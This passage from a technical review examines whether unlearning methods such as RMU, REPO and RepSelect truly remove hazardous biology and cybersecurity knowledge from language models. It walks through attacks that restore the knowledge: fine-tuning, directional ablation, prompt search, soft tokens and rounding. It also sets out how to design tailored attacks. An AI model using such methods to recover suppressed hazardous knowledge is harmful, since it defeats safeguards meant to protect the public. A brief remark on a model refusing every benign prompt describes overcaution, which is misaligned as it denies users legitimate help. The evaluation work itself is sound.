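where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 95% of its change, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 3%.

Dominant components carry what many texts on a subject have in common, while minor components carry details of individual texts. Training on ten general biology examples changes the model in similar ways along the dominant components, so the changes add up there, but they mostly cancel along the minor ones. If unlearning mainly disturbs the dominant components, the details of each fact remain almost untouched, and the model needs only a little training on related text to use them again.

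An attacker can do well without knowing the unlearning method, because unlearning and relearning both follow gradients that are largest along the dominant components. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore tends to reverse the unlearning wherever in the model it was applied, while ablation or inverse decoding works only if the attacker has correctly guessed which trace the unlearning left.

The measurements are more convincing than the derivation, which assumes that training barely changes the weights. For RMU, the derivation also treats the target vector as small noise, although RMU is vulnerable to ablation because that vector is large and constant.

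### Defences that change the minor components

RMU-MCU uses Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the average direction and the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss. The paper adds MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward outputs on forget-set text to be perpendicular to the original outputs. It also tests CIR, an earlier technique that removes common directions from each weight update, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors weights whose loss changes little when they are perturbed.

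The next table gives accuracy on held-out WMDP questions before and after Deeb and Roger's attack. Accuracy is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, after attack | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
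| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MCU alone barely helped RMU. Most of the improvement for MLP Breaking came from CIR, and in cybersecurity SAM was a slightly better final addition than MCU. Still, the best combinations kept accuracy after the attack close to chance while MMLU stayed at 64.5% or above, compared with 65.1% originally. These results are much better than those of any method Deeb and Roger tested on pre-trained knowledge.

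A control experiment supports the explanation. With MLP Breaking and CIR, removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones left cybersecurity accuracy at 37.6% after the attack, compared with 31.6% for MCU. But the held-out sets contain only about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The paper's other attack, which trains the model to match the original's activations on $T$, raised the strongest MCU model's cybersecurity score from 25.8% to 28.7%. Ordinary retraining had reached 31.6%, so the attack made for MCU was weaker than the generic one, although the paper calls it a stricter test. An attacker who knew about MCU might do better by rescaling the updates so that minor components recover as fast as dominant ones.

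Rounding is another untested threat. The strongest MCU models raised the loss on Wikipedia text by only about 0.1%, which suggests that unlearning changed the weights very little. Rounding the weights to 4 bits could undo changes that small, even if fine-tuning does not.

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, also blame small updates for the weakness of methods that act on output probabilities. Their defence, ALMPU, identifies the attention heads (parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens) most involved in hazardous answers and disturbs them during unlearning. They report that ALMPU resists fine-tuning better than RMU, NPO and DPO. But their attack may have been too mild, since fine-tuning on ten forget-set examples raised their RMU model's biology accuracy to only 48.4%, whereas Łucki and colleagues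 reached 62.4% with five.

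## When the tailored attack fails: newer methods tested by their authors

Researchers who propose a new unlearning method now often attack it themselves, and many reuse the ablation and prompt search that Łucki and colleagues adapted to RMU. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) uses that prompt search to represent its class of attacks. A reused attack can fail only because the new method leaves a different trace than RMU does.

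### RMU's attacks on REPO

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, introduce REPO, which trains a model to stop writing toxic text. The training data gives each prompt a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell from a token's activation in the last layer which kind of continuation the token belongs to. The language model meanwhile learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable:

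$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REPO}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's loss, which the language model is trained to raise. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalizes any change in the output probabilities on harmless text, and $\alpha$ balances the two.

The table gives average toxicity on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, before and after three attacks. Without unlearning, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma-2B scored 0.486.

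| Model and method | Before attack | Ablation | Prompt search | Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.208 | 0.294 |
| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.335 | 0.347 | 0.377 |
| GPT-2 Medium, RMU | 0.363 | 0.525 | 0.389 | 0.463 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.257 |
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.472 | 0.461 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.358 | 0.579 |

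REPO had the lowest toxicity after every attack. On GPT-2 Medium, however, ablation restored about a third of the toxicity REPO had removed. That was close to ablation's effect on NPO and slightly more than fine-tuning restored.

On Gemma-2B, ablation and prompt search had almost no effect on either REPO or RMU, even though both attacks were designed for RMU. Fine-tuning the same RMU model on ten examples made it more toxic than the original model, so its toxicity was easy to restore. The failure of ablation and prompt search on Gemma-2B is therefore very weak evidence that REPO is robust.

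The prompt search can also fail on methods closely related to RMU. Dang and colleagues ran it on models that add a meaningful vector instead of a random one, and the models scored only 26% to 41% on WMDP biology, although ablation had restored them almost to their original score.

Ablation suits RMU because RMU adds nearly the same vector to every forget-set token, so removing the direction of the average change removes nearly all of the change. REPO moves each toxic token toward a harmless counterpart for the same prompt, so the change varies from token to token. If it shifts one token by (2, 1) and another by (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), and removing that direction leaves shifts of (0, 1) and (0, −1). The prompt search also depends on details of RMU, such as which layers it edits and how its noise spreads through the prompt, so both attacks are in effect generic when used on REPO.

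Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues anticipate the opposite complaint, that the prompt search is unrealistically strong because it needs the original model. They reply that a defence should face the strongest adversary available. That is a good principle, but their adversary has a lot of access and doesn't exploit how REPO works. An attacker who did might start from REPO's two-layer discriminator, which has only 16 hidden units. On GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced toxicity to 0.240 with a linear discriminator and to 0.191 with the two-layer one, so the linear one evidently missed something. A larger classifier might find information that the two-layer one also misses.

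Other new methods were tested with generic attacks. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) train a classifier to recognize harmful material in a model's activations, then train the model until the classifier labels forget-set text harmless. Their main tests use fine-tuning and standard jailbreaks, none of which target the classifier. One automated jailbreak, AutoDAN, never succeeded against the unlearned model, but the model also refused every prompt in a test for needless refusals, so it may have resisted AutoDAN partly because it refuses too much.

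*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) describes a method that keeps weight changes out of the directions that harmless questions on the same subject use most. Unlearning reduced a Qwen model's compliance with hazardous requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, but putting one legitimate scientific example before the request raised it to 15.8%. The original model reached 37.4% with the same example, so unlearning still had an effect, though a simple prompt undid much of it.

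### RepSelect's diagnosis

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) designed an attack tailored to their own method. RepSelect builds on CIR, the filter on weight updates from Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. It is based on the observation that fine-tuning restores knowledge that older methods made a model forget, because fine-tuning and unlearning change the same dominant components.

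To measure the overlap, Sondej and colleagues ran biology text from the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the vectors entering a feed-forward layer. They ranked the directions along which these vectors vary most. For a weight change $\Delta W$, they then computed

$$\frac{\|\Delta W\,V_{50}\|^2}{\|\Delta W\,V_{K}\|^2}$$

where $V_{50}$ contains the 50 strongest directions and $V_K$ contains all the directions they analysed. The result was 33% to 41% for four older methods, 34% for an attacker who fine-tuned on forget-set data for 50 steps, and about 6% for RepSelect. On Qwen3.5-9B, the older methods and the attacker fell between 50% and 62%, and RepSelect was at about 4%.

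The detailed tables analyse $K=400$ directions, so an evenly spread change would put 12.5% in the top 50. The older methods and the attacker put well over that share there, and RepSelect puts less. But a model of this size has thousands of directions, and the measure ignores any part of an update outside the 400 analysed.

Sondej and colleagues describe the strong directions as shared with harmless text and the weak ones as specific to the forget set, but their measurements only partly support this. The ten strongest directions carry 19.3% of the variation in forget-set text and 4.5% of the variation in retain-set text, a ratio of 4.3. For the weakest hundred they analysed, the ratio is 1.4, so the strong directions are proportionally more specific to the forget set. Editing the strong directions is still risky, because each of the ten strongest carries about twelve times as much of the retain-set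 variation as each of the weak ones. The measurements therefore support the advice to avoid the strong directions better than they support calling the weak ones "forget-specific".

### The filter on weight gradients

RepSelect edits the feed-forward matrices. It first trains a temporary adapter, a small set of added weights, to bring out the unwanted behaviour. The adapter makes little difference for WMDP, but it helps against tendencies such as flattery or abuse that a model doesn't always show. With the adapter active, one pass through the forget set adds up the gradients for each matrix:

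$$G=\sum_t \mathbf{g}_t\,\mathbf{a}_t^{\top}$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the vector entering the matrix at token $t$ and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss at its output. The loss is the one used in gradient ascent. A singular value decomposition splits $G$ into directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ with strengths $\lambda_i$. RepSelect takes the 512 strongest and weakens each input vector along them:

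$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\frac{\lambda_i-\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths. The filter leaves the weakest of the 512 directions, and all directions outside the 512, unchanged. If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest, the filter keeps a tenth of the component along it. RepSelect filters the output gradients the same way, so the update along that direction shrinks by a factor of 100 in total.

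The method then discards the adapter and changes the weights in a single step. Sondej and colleagues limited how far this change could move the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, and they applied the same limit to the older methods.

### Four comparisons with plain fine-tuning

The adaptive attacker has the weights and some forget-set data that doesn't overlap with the test questions. They estimate the strong directions from this data and apply RepSelect's filter to every fine-tuning gradient, which concentrates the training in the weak directions RepSelect edited.

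There was good reason to expect this attack to work. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues that ordinary fine-tuning reverses CIR's changes slowly because those changes lie in directions where the relearning loss has little curvature, so an attacker who concentrates on those directions might reverse them faster.

The next table gives the highest score each of the two attacks reached during ten passes through the data. The score is the average probability per token that the model assigns to the correct answer or, for animal abuse, to a harmful reply.

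| Model and target | Original | Unlearned | After plain fine-tuning | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

The adaptive attack was weaker in all four cases, and Sondej and colleagues conclude that knowing the method gives an attacker no advantage.

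### Does knowing the method bring no advantage?

In the four comparisons, one use of this knowledge didn't help. The adaptive attacker largely gives up the strong directions, while plain fine-tuning can use every direction. The experiment was still worth doing, because a restriction like this can help if it stops the attacker from wasting a short training run. But when a restricted attack does worse than an unrestricted one, the restriction is the most likely explanation.

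The attack also did poorly on models that were easy to restore. RMU lowered Qwen's animal-abuse score to 0.034, and the adaptive attack raised it only to 0.048, even though Sondej and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning reversed the older methods almost completely on animal abuse. The attack raised the score of the original Qwen model, which had nothing to recover, by 0.014, compared with 0.012 for the RepSelect model. It seems to have taught every model slightly more of the behaviour without recovering anything specific.

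Sondej and colleagues tuned the attacker's learning rate so that the score levelled off within the ten passes. This makes it unlikely that the attack just stopped too early, but it doesn't show that another version of the attack would level off at the same score. In support of their conclusion, they fairly point out that they chose RepSelect's settings to resist plain fine-tuning. This should have put the plain attack at a disadvantage, but it still recovered more than the tailored one.

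They also tried a second attack on Llama biology. It completely removes the 512 strongest directions and trains only in those that remain. At the best of three step sizes, it raised the score from 2.0% to 2.7%, while plain fine-tuning reached 3.8% in the same set of tests. This attack is even more restricted than the first, so its failure adds little evidence.

Plain fine-tuning apparently recovers much of the behaviour without reversing RepSelect's edit. It can make an answer more probable through strong directions that RepSelect barely touched. This also limits what a proof in the paper can guarantee. The proof assumes that the attacker's weight change has the same pattern of directions as the forget-set gradient $G$, with singular values $\sigma_i$. The share of the attack that falls outside the top $k$ directions is then

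$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

A small $\epsilon_k$ means that the attack barely affects the edited directions, but the model's answers could still change. An attacker who adapts would violate the assumption.

An attacker who knows how RepSelect works could also try attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Inverse decoding is an obvious one to try, because RepSelect uses the gradient ascent loss, which can push the right answer below all the others. The published scores don't show whether RepSelect overshoots in this way. Its biology score on Llama is 0.001 with five worked examples in the prompt, but this can't be accuracy on four-option questions, because the original Qwen model scores only 0.102 on the same measure without examples, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Counting how often the right option ranks last of the four would show whether RepSelect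 overshoots.

Sondej and colleagues left out jailbreaks because they target refusal training, which RepSelect doesn't use. That is a good reason to skip GCG, but not the search used by Łucki and colleagues, which matches activations instead of breaking down refusals.

### The case for RepSelect

The evidence that RepSelect protects against known attacks on knowledge is much stronger than the evidence from the adaptive attack. In the biology tests, plain fine-tuning had a recovery fraction of only 0.11 on Llama and 0.25 on Qwen. Worked examples in the prompt brought the NPO version of Llama to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517, but left the RepSelect version at 0.001.

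Rounding the Llama weights to four bits didn't help either, even though RepSelect makes small changes, which rounding might have erased. The score was 2.0% before rounding and 1.9% after. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology articles raised the score only to 2.1%.

A model can also seem to resist fine-tuning because unlearning has badly damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that some recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed. This doesn't seem to explain RepSelect's results, since Llama's MMLU score was 64.0% before biology unlearning and 63.8% after.

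After fine-tuning, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method. This headline comparison is less informative because the limit on changes to Wikipedia predictions meant that some older methods had unlearned little before the attack. On Llama biology, for example, NPO had lowered the score only from 16.0% to 13.7%. Looser limits didn't close the gap. The older methods stayed above 11% after fine-tuning, while RepSelect fell to 0.5% at the loosest limit. By then, however, RepSelect's MMLU score had dropped from 71.3% to 49.4% (on a different scoring from the figures above).

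RepSelect protects much less against unwanted tendencies. On animal abuse, plain fine-tuning raised both models' scores above the original's. Some of that increase is new learning, because the attacker trains on harmful replies, so the fair comparison is with an original model given the same training. RepSelect's reduction in probability can then be as small as 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that over a 50-token reply this leaves about 0.1% of the original probability. But that is the probability of one exact reply, and a model can word a harmful reply in many ways.

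### Tests by other researchers

Sondej and colleagues invite others to design more adaptive attacks, but as of early December 2026, nobody else appears to have published one against RepSelect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* comes closest, as it also tests its activation-matching attack on RepSelect's predecessor, MLP Breaking with CIR. The attack raised accuracy on held-out biology questions from 20.5% to 31.8%, slightly above the level ordinary retraining reached. In cybersecurity, the two attacks were about equally effective.

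The test used so few questions that the biology difference could be due to chance. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since they were comparing CIR with their own method. Still, their attacker could use any direction in the weights, so the test is a better model for a future attack on RepSelect than either restricted test.

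## Designing a tailored attack and checking what it shows

Sondej and colleagues invite others to attack RepSelect. Anyone who does so, or who tests another new method, first has to work out how the method's training changes the model. They also have to make sure that whatever the attack brings out was already in the model.

### Forgetting where an invented author was born

Suppose a developer has trained a model on the birthplaces of 40 invented authors, each born in one of 20 towns. One author, Odalys Brenner, was born in Porto. The developer then applies Decoy, a made-up unlearning method that trains the model to name a wrong town.

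The evaluator begins with the training objective and the code, because a short description often leaves out details that matter. In Decoy's code, the forget loss for one question is

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\Big(0,\;2-\big(z_d-\max_{j\neq d} z_j\big)\Big)$$

where $z_d$ is the logit of the decoy, which the code draws at random from the 19 wrong towns, and $z_j$ are the logits of the other towns. The loss is zero once the decoy leads every other town by 2, and training then stops changing the answer.

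This is enough to predict a trace. Each training step raises the decoy's logit and lowers that of its strongest rival, which at first is the true town. Training should therefore stop soon after the decoy overtakes the true town, leaving the true town in second place. The table shows possible logits for Odalys Brenner, whose decoy is Ghent.

| Town | Original model | After Decoy | Model never trained on her |
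|---|---|---|---|
| Porto | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Turin | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ghent | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Next, the evaluator checks that the trace exists. This requires the true birthplaces of a few forgotten authors, who should then be left out when measuring the attack. For example, the true town might come second for eight of ten such authors. By chance, it would come second for about one in 19, since the decoy in first place is always wrong. If the true town came second only once, the evaluator should go back to the code, because an attack on a trace that isn't there will fail whether or not the model retains the birthplaces.

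Based on the trace, the attack crosses out the top town and takes the next one. For Odalys Brenner, this gives Porto. Inverse decoding would fail because Decoy doesn't push the true town to the bottom. An evaluator who sees only text could ask the question again as multiple choice, leaving out the town the model had just named. An attack should also avoid giving up routes that a simpler attack could use, as Sondej and colleagues' attack on RepSelect did.

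Suppose the attack names the right town for 21 of the 30 remaining authors. The original model named all 30 towns correctly and the unlearned model named none, so the recovery fraction is 0.70. The evaluator then runs the same attack on a model trained without data about the authors. If the attack gets only one or two towns right, as chance would predict, it isn't creating the answers. Applying Decoy to that model and attacking it again would show whether the unlearning itself leaks birthplaces. It might, because the code uses the true town to exclude it from the possible decoys.

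The evaluator also needs to know how often the attack misses knowledge that is still there. Measuring this requires running the attack on a model that certainly still holds the birthplaces, like the one Deeb and Roger built to check their retraining attack. If the attack finds 24 of 30 birthplaces in that model, it misses six even when nothing has been forgotten, so the nine misses in the real test are weak evidence of forgetting.

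Hu and colleagues took similar steps for gradient ascent. They started from its objective, designed a search to match it, and used a retrained model as a control. They note that stronger attacks may exist, because theirs used only output probabilities and not the retain set, training settings or activations.

### What each attack needs

Łucki and colleagues list the resources each of their attacks requires. One, the logit lens, decodes each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer. In the table, "helps" means the attack works without the resource but usually recovers more with it.

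| Attack | Original model | Forget-set data | Access to the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Not needed | Not needed | Read activations |
| Fine-tuning | Not needed | Helps | Change weights |
| Pruning | Not needed | Helps | Change weights |
| Directional ablation | Helps | Helps | Change activations |
| Adapted prompt search | Needed | Prompts that the model refuses are enough | Write prompts |

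The last column gives the access needed to carry out an attack. Preparing the prompt search takes much more access, because finding the text required gradients from the unlearned model and activations from both models. Once the text is found, anyone can type it in.

Losing access to the original model doesn't always weaken an attack. Without it, ablation recovered about ten points less from RMU. On the model trained to refuse, ablation reached 56.1% in biology with either the original model or MMLU questions as the contrast, but only 47.8% with Wikipedia. For NPO, Wikipedia worked better than the original model, while MMLU questions worked worse, at 42.2%. An evaluator should therefore try several substitutes, even when the original model is available.

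The logit lens has the fewest requirements, but it also recovered the least knowledge. At its best layer, it scored 31.8% on RMU, 38.6% on NPO and 48.2% on the refusal-trained model. Ablation fully restored the same RMU model, so an evaluator who only reads activations can miss knowledge that the later layers could still use.

Knowing the format of the unlearning data also helps. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* fine-tuned two models, one that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and one that had unlearned from scientific papers. Relearning usually took fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

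### When the attack supplies the answer

A prompt enters the network as a list of vectors, one for each token. In a soft token attack, the attacker adds vectors that don't have to match any real word, and adjusts them by gradient until the model produces a chosen text. Earlier researchers had used such attacks to argue that unlearned models still held their knowledge. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the attack can support that conclusion. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who trained a classifier to detect unlearned models.)

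They compared models never trained on TOFU's invented authors, models trained on them, and models trained on them and then put through one of seven unlearning methods. For each question, they optimized the added vectors for up to 3,000 steps to produce the right answer. When that failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. If the attack measured knowledge, it should have needed more vectors for the models never trained on the authors.

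| Model | Never trained on the authors | Trained on them | Unlearned, range over seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.07 | 2.95 | 3.06–3.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.11 | 3.21 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences in these averages was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove the models equal, because the number of vectors varied a lot between questions. Chen and colleagues also made models produce strings of random characters, which were very unlikely to be in any training data. One added vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten for more than 400. A random string of 150 characters contains about 980 bits of information, while a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold over 65,000.

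The attack can do this because the attacker's loss contains the answer. Its success is therefore no evidence of what a model knows, and Chen and colleagues warn against taking it as proof that the seven unlearning methods failed. Researchers can check any attack by asking whether it was built using the answers to the test questions. Directional ablation was not, because its directions are averages over other questions.

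The prompt search of Łucki and colleagues is harder to judge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* points out that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and that the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions take about 1,430. This shows only that the answers could fit in the optimized text, and the search used just six of the questions.

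In a more worrying experiment from the same work, the researchers trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimize a piece of text on that model. Placing this text before every question raised the score of the model's ordinary version from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though that version had unlearned nothing and so had no suppression to undo. The text may have carried over information from the overfitted model, or it may only have helped a small model use what it already knew. Either way, some of the 24 points that the prompt search restored to RMU may not be recovered knowledge. Testing the original model with the prompt from that search would help to show how many.

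Fine-tuning can also raise scores without recovering any knowledge. The same researchers trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other invented authors rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers. The questions probably share patterns of phrasing that reveal the right option.

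### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to leave the weights alone and keep the test answers out of the attack, but this limits what an evaluator can find. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, then tried 4-bit rounding, prompt attacks, jailbreaks and worked examples in the prompt. None of these restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning did. The paper concluded that the information could not be reached without substantially changing the weights. That conclusion seems premature, because none of the four attacks targeted what gradient ascent does to the ranking of answers.

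If the evaluator does train the model, the training data should contain nothing about the target. Less related data gives clearer evidence but makes the attack weaker. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers made a model forget a link between two names, then trained it on various texts. English text ending in one of the names restored the link every time, while Japanese text ending in the same name restored it 9% of the time. A list of women's names restored it 20% of the time and gibberish 9%. Without training, the rate was 0%. In *BLUR* (2025), which tested gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, even barely relevant text helped the attack, and closely related text helped more.

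Deeb and Roger's design avoids most of this trade-off because they train the model on forgotten facts that carry no information about the facts they test. But the design only works when the forget set consists of independent facts, which is easier to arrange for birthplaces than for laboratory techniques.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* mistakenly attributes RMU's rise to 62.4% in biology to training on five retain-set examples. Łucki and colleagues used forget-set examples for that result. Their retain-set examples worked nearly as well, so the conclusion that RMU is easy to undo still holds.

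Evaluators can use stronger attacks, even training on the forget set, if they also run them on a control model that never saw that data. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing methods and metrics, measures how fast a knowledge score rises during relearning in an unlearned model and in a retrained one. Only a faster rise in the unlearned model suggests that it had retained some of the knowledge. For hazardous biology, where retraining is too expensive for anyone, evaluators could at least publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may put into the model, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* proposes. The bits in a prompt are easy to count, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much information a model gains from a fine-tuning example.

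### Scores, formats and the best of many attacks

A method-aware attack can raise a multiple-choice score without making the model useful. The researchers who proposed the injection budget found that the adapted prompt search reached 53.9% in biology when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but only 26.3%, little better than without the attack, when they checked what the model wrote. Fine-tuning gave a similar gap, especially for NPO.

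The scoring method can change which unlearning method looks better. The same researchers searched for the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer. When the model only had to prefer the right letter among four, the search succeeded slightly less often on the RMU and NPO models than on the original model. When it had to write the answer, the search succeeded less often on the RMU model than on the original in biology and cybersecurity, but tended to succeed more often on the NPO model.

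Prompt format also affects the scores. Łucki and colleagues trained an early refusal model only on questions formatted with the chat template. It scored 28.7% in biology with the template and 46.8% without it. Another version, trained only on text without the template, scored 61.7% with it, close to the original model's 63.5%. An evaluator who tested only with the template would have found the first model well protected and the second barely changed. For their final models, Łucki and colleagues used the template on half of the training examples.

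Evaluators also tend to report the best of many attacks, layers or settings. If they choose it on the test questions, luck inflates the result. On 1,273 questions, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the best of 32 independent guessing runs would average about 27.5%. Łucki and colleagues report logit lens results for the best layer, so those results are only slightly too high. On 29 questions, about the number in the biology tests of RMU-MCU, the best of 32 guessing runs would average about 42%. Choosing the attack on half the questions and reporting its score on the other half removes this inflation.

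### Auditing with planted data

An attack designed by hand can only exploit traces that the evaluator thought to look for. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, instead run an algorithm many times on data they control and let the results show what it leaves behind. They measure this with a number $\varepsilon$. In the simplest form of the definition, for every set $S$ of possible models,

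$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model}\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{reference model}\in S]$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The reference comes from training without the forget set. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, nobody can tell the two apart, and if it is 1, their probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 2.7. Some "certified" unlearning algorithms come with a proof that $\varepsilon$ stays below a stated value.

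For each run, the auditor randomly splits a pool of candidate examples in half. One half goes into the training data and the algorithm then unlearns it, while the model never sees the other half. In 50 practice runs, the auditor records the finished model's confidence in the right answer for examples from both halves. In ten more runs, the auditor uses these records to guess which examples the model had unlearned, and may skip the doubtful ones. If the guesses are right more often than a given $\varepsilon$ allows, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the true $\varepsilon$ is higher.

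Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a small image classifier and a small model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ were very small for two certified algorithms, which they tested only on images, and mostly much larger for three methods without a valid guarantee.

| Method | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, then retain-set training | 79.5 | 0.17 |
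| Retain-set training only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |

The Hessian-based update uses the curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of deleting data. It has a proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and the difference showed up in the audit.

A high bound can disprove a guarantee without anyone having to predict what trace unlearning leaves. If forgotten examples end up with unusually low confidence, as gradient ascent can cause, the practice runs will reveal it. A low bound is much weaker evidence. The bound of 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare could mean either that little trace remained or that confidence scores didn't capture it.

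The audit also tests an algorithm rather than a particular finished model. It needs dozens of complete training runs, which rules it out for knowledge from pre-training, though it might be practical for facts that a developer adds by fine-tuning. Finally, it detects whether the model was trained on an example and then unlearned it, but does not recover what the example contained. In the invented case, it could show that Decoy had been applied to Odalys Brenner without revealing that she was born in Porto.

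### Measuring what is left in the activations

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look for leftover information in a single unlearned model, which they compare with the original. They train one simple classifier on each model's activations to tell whether a question belongs to the forget set, and require the two classifiers to agree. The information that both can extract is the residual knowledge. With $Y$ for membership in the forget set and $B$ for the original model's activations,

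$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unlearned}}+I_{\text{residual}}$$

The total is at most one bit, because a question either belongs to the forget set or doesn't. For Llama on TOFU, the residual was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. Across three model families, the residual correlated more strongly with the success of fine-tuning attacks (0.60 to 0.71) than with the success of ablation (0.45 to 0.56).

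By this measure, RMU left the least residual information of the five methods Goel and colleagues tested, yet ablation had restored an RMU model's WMDP scores in full. The two experiments used different models and data, but the mismatch is plausible because Goel and colleagues apply their classifiers to the last layer, where RMU's noise could hide information that is still readable in earlier layers. They note that their estimate is a lower bound, so it gives good reason to fail a model with a high residual but not to pass one with a low residual. Like the planted-data audit, the estimate measures membership rather than answers.

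Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, use a different signal, which they get by taking the activations for a question and subtracting those for the same question with the identifying name removed. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. In ten models, they scattered less for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors. Some of that contrast may not reflect knowledge, because the 100 TOFU questions cover at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world.

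After unlearning, models with more scattered differences were harder to attack with worked examples in the prompt (a correlation of about −0.5 across about 45 models). But Peleg and colleagues found that the direction of the relationship depends on the attack, so a single score can't measure how well a model would resist all attacks.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) introduces a score based on copying activations between models and observing the effect. The score came first among 20 metrics in a test that included separating 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. It needs a retrained model as a reference, so it is impractical for hazardous knowledge. The separation test is also easier than the real task, because none of those 60 models had been trained to hide knowledge.
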